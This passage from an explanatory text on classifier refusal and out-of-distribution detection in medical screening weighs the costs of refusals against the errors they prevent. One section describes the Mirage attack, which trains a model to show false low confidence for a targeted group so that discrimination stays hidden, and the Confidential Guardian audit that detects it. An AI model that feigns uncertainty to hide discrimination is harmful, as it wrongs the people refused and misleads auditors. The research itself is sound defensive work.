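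With a perfect detector, the conservative rule refuses few images when OOD images are rare, but with the detector in the table it refuses about 500 familiar images however rare the OOD ones are. Suppose the classifier would misread half of the OOD images and 1% of the familiar ones. With an OOD share of 2%, the 630 refusals prevent about 75 errors, which is worthwhile if an error is more than 8.4 times as bad as a refusal. With a share of 0.1%, about 507 refusals prevent eight or nine errors, so an error has to be about 60 times as bad as a refusal. If an error is 50 times as bad, as in the earlier X-ray example, the detector is worth using when the OOD share is 2% but not when it is 0.1%.

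The hospital can estimate π from its overall refusal rate r, using π = (r − f)/(t − f). A refusal rate of 6.3% gives a share of 2%, and a rise to 11.5% would suggest it had reached 10%. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) likewise uses a detector to estimate how often shift occurs while the system is running, then calculates the classifier's expected accuracy.

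This estimate depends on t, which varies with the kind of OOD image. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on different OOD datasets at the same threshold, the share of images accepted varied by 12.7 to 16.4 percentage points. Random sampling explained less than two points of this variation.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows what a system gains by refusing more. Engineers score test images with the detector, then plot coverage (the share of images the model still answers) against risk (the error rate on those images) at every threshold. A good score makes the system refuse the likeliest errors first, so risk falls as coverage falls. The curve is flat if the score is useless.

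*A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment* (White, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) includes similar curves for a phone app for Indian cotton farmers. The farmers photograph the insects caught in their traps, and the app counts the pests and advises them on what to do. In one season, an ideal system that refused the worst 10% of photographs would have cut the average counting error by almost 66%. Near-perfect counts would have required refusing 90% of photographs, which White and colleagues consider too great a burden on farmers.

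As a classifier becomes more robust, refusing the same inputs prevents fewer errors. In the next table, 9,000 images come from the hospital's usual scanner, where the classifier misreads 1%, and 1,000 come from a new scanner. A perfect detector refuses every image from the new scanner, so in every row coverage is 90% and the error rate on the accepted images is 1%.

| Accuracy on the new scanner | Error rate without refusals | Error rate with refusals | Refusals per error prevented |
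|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 |

In the last row, the hospital gives up a tenth of its coverage and the error rate stays the same.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

A hospital can't draw the whole curve for changes it hasn't foreseen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studied how to set a threshold in this situation. It used the model-specific definition and tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks.

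They tuned each threshold either on familiar images alone or on familiar images plus examples of the threat being tested, the eight other threats, or all nine. Adding only the threat being tested worked best. But developers who had such images would normally train the classifier on them, and a monitor is mainly meant for unexpected threats. Without those images, tuning on familiar images alone worked better than adding a mixture of other threats.

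The result also depended on what the tuning tried to maximise. Dang and colleagues first used F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, and in 116 of 864 experiments the chosen threshold refused everything. This can happen when most of the tuning images are errors. If 80% are, refusing everything gives a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. They also tried the g-mean,

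√(share of errors refused × share of correct answers accepted),

which is zero for a monitor that refuses everything. When they tuned on familiar images alone, the g-mean was the better choice. It also gave a better balance than the usual threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, which refused fewer correct answers but missed more errors.

However, the g-mean doesn't account for how common errors are. Suppose the classifier would misclassify 200 of 10,000 images. One threshold refuses 70% of the errors and accepts 95% of the correct answers, for a g-mean of 0.815. Another refuses 85% and accepts 80%, for a g-mean of 0.825. The second scores higher, but it refuses 1,500 more images to prevent 30 more errors, so it is better only if an error is more than 50 times as bad as a refusal.

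The hospital should therefore use its own estimates of costs and error rates where it has them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends a simpler approach: setting the threshold by how many alarms the staff can handle. This keeps the workload manageable but doesn't ensure that the system is safe enough to use.

### Rare but severe errors

The 60 OOD images that the detector accepted might cause little harm on average but still lead to a disaster. Vasiliuk (2025) therefore argues against judging OOD risk by its average in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and instead considers the expected maximum risk over a limited number of inputs.

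For example, suppose the classifier makes ordinary mistakes on 1% of images, each with a loss of one unit, and one in 1,000 of the accepted OOD images leads to a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units. The average loss is 0.016 units per image, however many images the classifier receives. Over 10,000 images, there is about a 6% chance of at least one disaster, and the expected largest single loss is about 59 units. Over a million images, at least one disaster is almost certain, and the expected largest single loss is about 998 units. A small clinic and a national screening programme could therefore reasonably choose different thresholds for the same classifier.

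Vasiliuk also found that errors on familiar inputs often make up most of the total risk in popular image benchmarks. The same is true in the base-rate example when 2% of images are OOD. Of the images it answers, the classifier misreads about 93 familiar ones and 30 OOD ones. Vasiliuk recommends making protection against OOD images adequate and then focusing on reducing errors on familiar inputs.

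### What happens to the refused patients

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, measured how much refusal reduces the usefulness of screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They photographed the eyes of patients at a German diabetes centre without drops to widen the pupils. Ophthalmologists also examined all 1,716 patients after their pupils were widened, and these diagnoses served as the correct answers.

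One program, IDx-DR, refused 438 patients (25.5%) because of poor image quality. Another 133 had no images or too few for IDx-DR to use. A second program, RetCAD, flagged images from 120 patients as poor but still gave them a severity score. The table assumes that every patient without a result sees an ophthalmologist.

| Program | Patients without a result | Patients referred | Severe cases missed |
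|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 571 | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 98 | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold for referral | 98 | 766 | 2 |

With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed at most as many severe cases as IDx-DR and referred 134 fewer patients. This comparison slightly favors RetCAD, because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the threshold using the same patients. An ophthalmologist who saw only the photographs could grade just 71% of patients, so IDx-DR's refusals weren't excessive by human standards.

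The published sensitivities imply that about 130 of the 571 patients without an IDx-DR result, or 23%, had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of those who got a result. These 130 patients benefit from a refusal only if they attend the follow-up examination, and *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* describes attendance after referral as poorer than it should be. If 30% of them did not attend, 39 people would go undiagnosed, more than twice the 18 whose disease IDx-DR missed on the images it accepted.

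Refusal rates vary widely between AI programs that screen for diabetic retinopathy. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of such programs in use, reports that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the program rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. By contrast, in a field test in India described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not assess 50 of 686 eyes, and the program recognised only 8% of those 50 as ungradable.

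Published accuracy figures often leave out the usefulness lost to refusal. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. IDx-DR detected 90% of the patients with more than mild disease for whom it gave a result, but only 53% of all patients with more than mild disease.

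### Workload, delay and ignored alarms

The images that a program leaves to people also tend to take longer to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a program that German radiologists could use when reading breast X-rays. The program tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist found nothing in an examination it had rated highly suspicious.

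The program tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal among the 260,739 women whose radiologists used it. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the rest. By these figures, leaving the examinations tagged normal to the program would save only about 46% of the reading time.

Refusals can also cause long delays, because they tend to come in bursts. In the base-rate example, suppose the 10,000 images arrive every week and radiologists can review 650 refusals in that time, which is enough when 2% of images are OOD. If a new scanner raises that share to 10%, refusals increase to 1,150 a week, and after four weeks 2,000 patients are waiting. The delay also affects patients whose images came from the old scanner.

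A person who sees many false alarms may start to dismiss them. In the mammography study, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, although only about six in 1,000 women in the study had cancer. By comparison, if 1.4% of refusals involve an OOD image, a radiologist will see about 70 refusals of ordinary images for each refusal of an OOD image.

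### Refused inputs as training data

A radiologist who reads a refused image also labels it, so some of this work can be reused for training. White and colleagues designed their cotton app to keep refused photographs for later training, though the farmer gets no advice. The app's counts became less accurate each season as farmers sent in more varied photographs, but always improved when the training data included photographs from the same season.

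Some refused images are not useful, however. Farmers also sent photographs of bicycles and whole cotton fields, and annotators disagreed about many unclear photographs of traps. Refused images are a biased sample, too. If a detector accepts the new scanner's clearest images and refuses the rest, the classifier's error rate will probably be higher on the refused images than on all the scanner's images, so the hospital should also check a random sample of accepted images.

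### Who gets refused?

An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. A detector that refuses 5% of all patients could be refusing 40% of a group that makes up one-twentieth of patients and only about 3% of everyone else. In eye screening, cataracts and small pupils make images harder to grade, so a detector will probably refuse patients with these conditions more often.

Refusal can also make the remaining answers worse for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers that refuse when their confidence is low. One was trained to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose disease may still be untreated.

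Suppose the classifier is right about 40 of 100 such patients, 30 of them with low confidence, and wrong about 60, 20 of them with low confidence. If it refuses the low-confidence cases, 10 correct answers and 40 errors remain, so its accuracy on this group falls from 40% to 20%.

Refusing more inputs always raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But accuracy for the worst-performing group fell on one dataset, rose and fell on three (including the chest X-rays), and rose slowly on the fifth, where refusing half of the inputs raised it from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group on that dataset went from 77% to 95%. Refusing at random across groups, with the same total numbers of correct and wrong answers, would have been better for the worst group.

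When Jones and colleagues instead trained classifiers to be similarly accurate across groups, refusals improved accuracy for every group. This method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to. A conservative detector wouldn't solve the problem with chest tubes, because an X-ray without a tube resembles the training images.

A conservative detector can also create inequality by refusing people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method, PQ learning, in such cases. Their example is commercial programs that infer gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers trained them on light-skinned ones. Because uneven refusals can also be harmful, they recommend collecting more diverse data, even if it costs more, or not using machine learning at all.

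### Refusal as an excuse

An institution might also deliberately make its model refuse to decide certain people's cases. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a particular group without openly rejecting them. The lender labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them to a review so demanding that many applicants give up. Regulators see fewer rejections and are less likely to suspect discrimination.

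To show that this is possible, Rabanser and colleagues developed an attack called Mirage. For people outside the targeted group, the model trains as usual. For those inside it, training pushes the probability of the correct answer towards

ε + (1 − ε)/C,

where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small constant. With two answers and ε = 0.2, this is 0.6. The model still gives the right answer, but a rule that refuses anything below 0.7 will withhold it.

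In a test on credit data, the attack targeted applicants for home improvement loans who were under 35 and had credit scores below 600. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong. The attack does show up in the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, because a model that is right 94% of the time should not be only 60% confident.

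Their defence, Confidential Guardian, checks for this mismatch without making the lender reveal its model. An auditor supplies test cases, and the lender commits cryptographically to one model. The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true, to show that the committed model produced the results and that its confidence and accuracy differ by less than a set limit at every confidence level.

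The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model. For an image model that estimates age from faces, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per image, so 1,000 images would take almost four days. The test cases must include enough people from the targeted group. A failed check doesn't show bad intent, because models can also be badly calibrated by accident.

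The conservative rule leaves another loophole. A lender could omit a group from its training data and let a detector that works as intended refuse the group's members as unfamiliar. The lender's confidence scores could still be perfectly calibrated, because these refusals wouldn't depend on them. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare refusal rates between groups and ask why the training data excluded some groups.

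### Ways to lose fewer correct answers

A hospital has alternatives to refusing every image from a new scanner. It could show the classifier's answers with a warning, send only the least certain images to a radiologist, or collect images from the scanner and retrain the classifier.

The next table compares these options for 1,000 images from a scanner on which the classifier is 90% accurate. It assumes that radiologists make no mistakes and that doctors who see a warning ask for a second reading half the time. The least certain images, which are sent to a radiologist, include 70 of the 100 errors, and retraining reduces the error rate to 1%. The last two columns give the total burden, measured in readings, if an error is as bad as five or 50 readings.

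| Response | Radiologist readings | Errors remaining | Cost, error = 5 readings | Cost, error = 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answer with a warning | 500 | 50 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Send the 300 least certain to a radiologist | 300 | 30 | 450 | 1,800 |
| Retrain, then answer all | 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |

If errors do fairly little harm, all three alternatives are better than refusing everything. If errors do serious harm, only retraining is better, and its figures leave out the cost of collecting and labelling the images. In that case, refusing everything is the hospital's best option until the retrained classifier is ready. For an agent that can't wait for a person, these options also require a safe fallback.

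The mammography program combines several levels of response, because radiologists still read the examinations it tags as normal. Among the women whose radiologists used the program, 20 with a normal tag had cancer, which fully automatic decisions would have missed. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it. But they chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

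The operator decides how much work to leave to people. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists reductions in reading workload of 38% to 63%, and says these depend on the chosen threshold rather than the technology. Which cases people read also matters. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways to divide liver-cancer screening between radiologists and software. In the best one, radiologists rechecked images that the software had cleared, and the workload still fell by 54.5%.

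Finally, a hospital can use a different threshold for each type of unfamiliar input. Checking a file's metadata can reject a CT slice with almost no false refusals. The hospital can relax the threshold for a new scanner once radiologists have tested the classifier on its images, and keep a strict one for unknown diseases. But false refusals add up across detectors. If three independent detectors each accept 95% of familiar images, together they refuse about 14%. The hospital could keep the total at 5% by setting each detector to accept about 98.3%, or by allowing more false refusals from the detector that guards against the worst errors and fewer from the other two.
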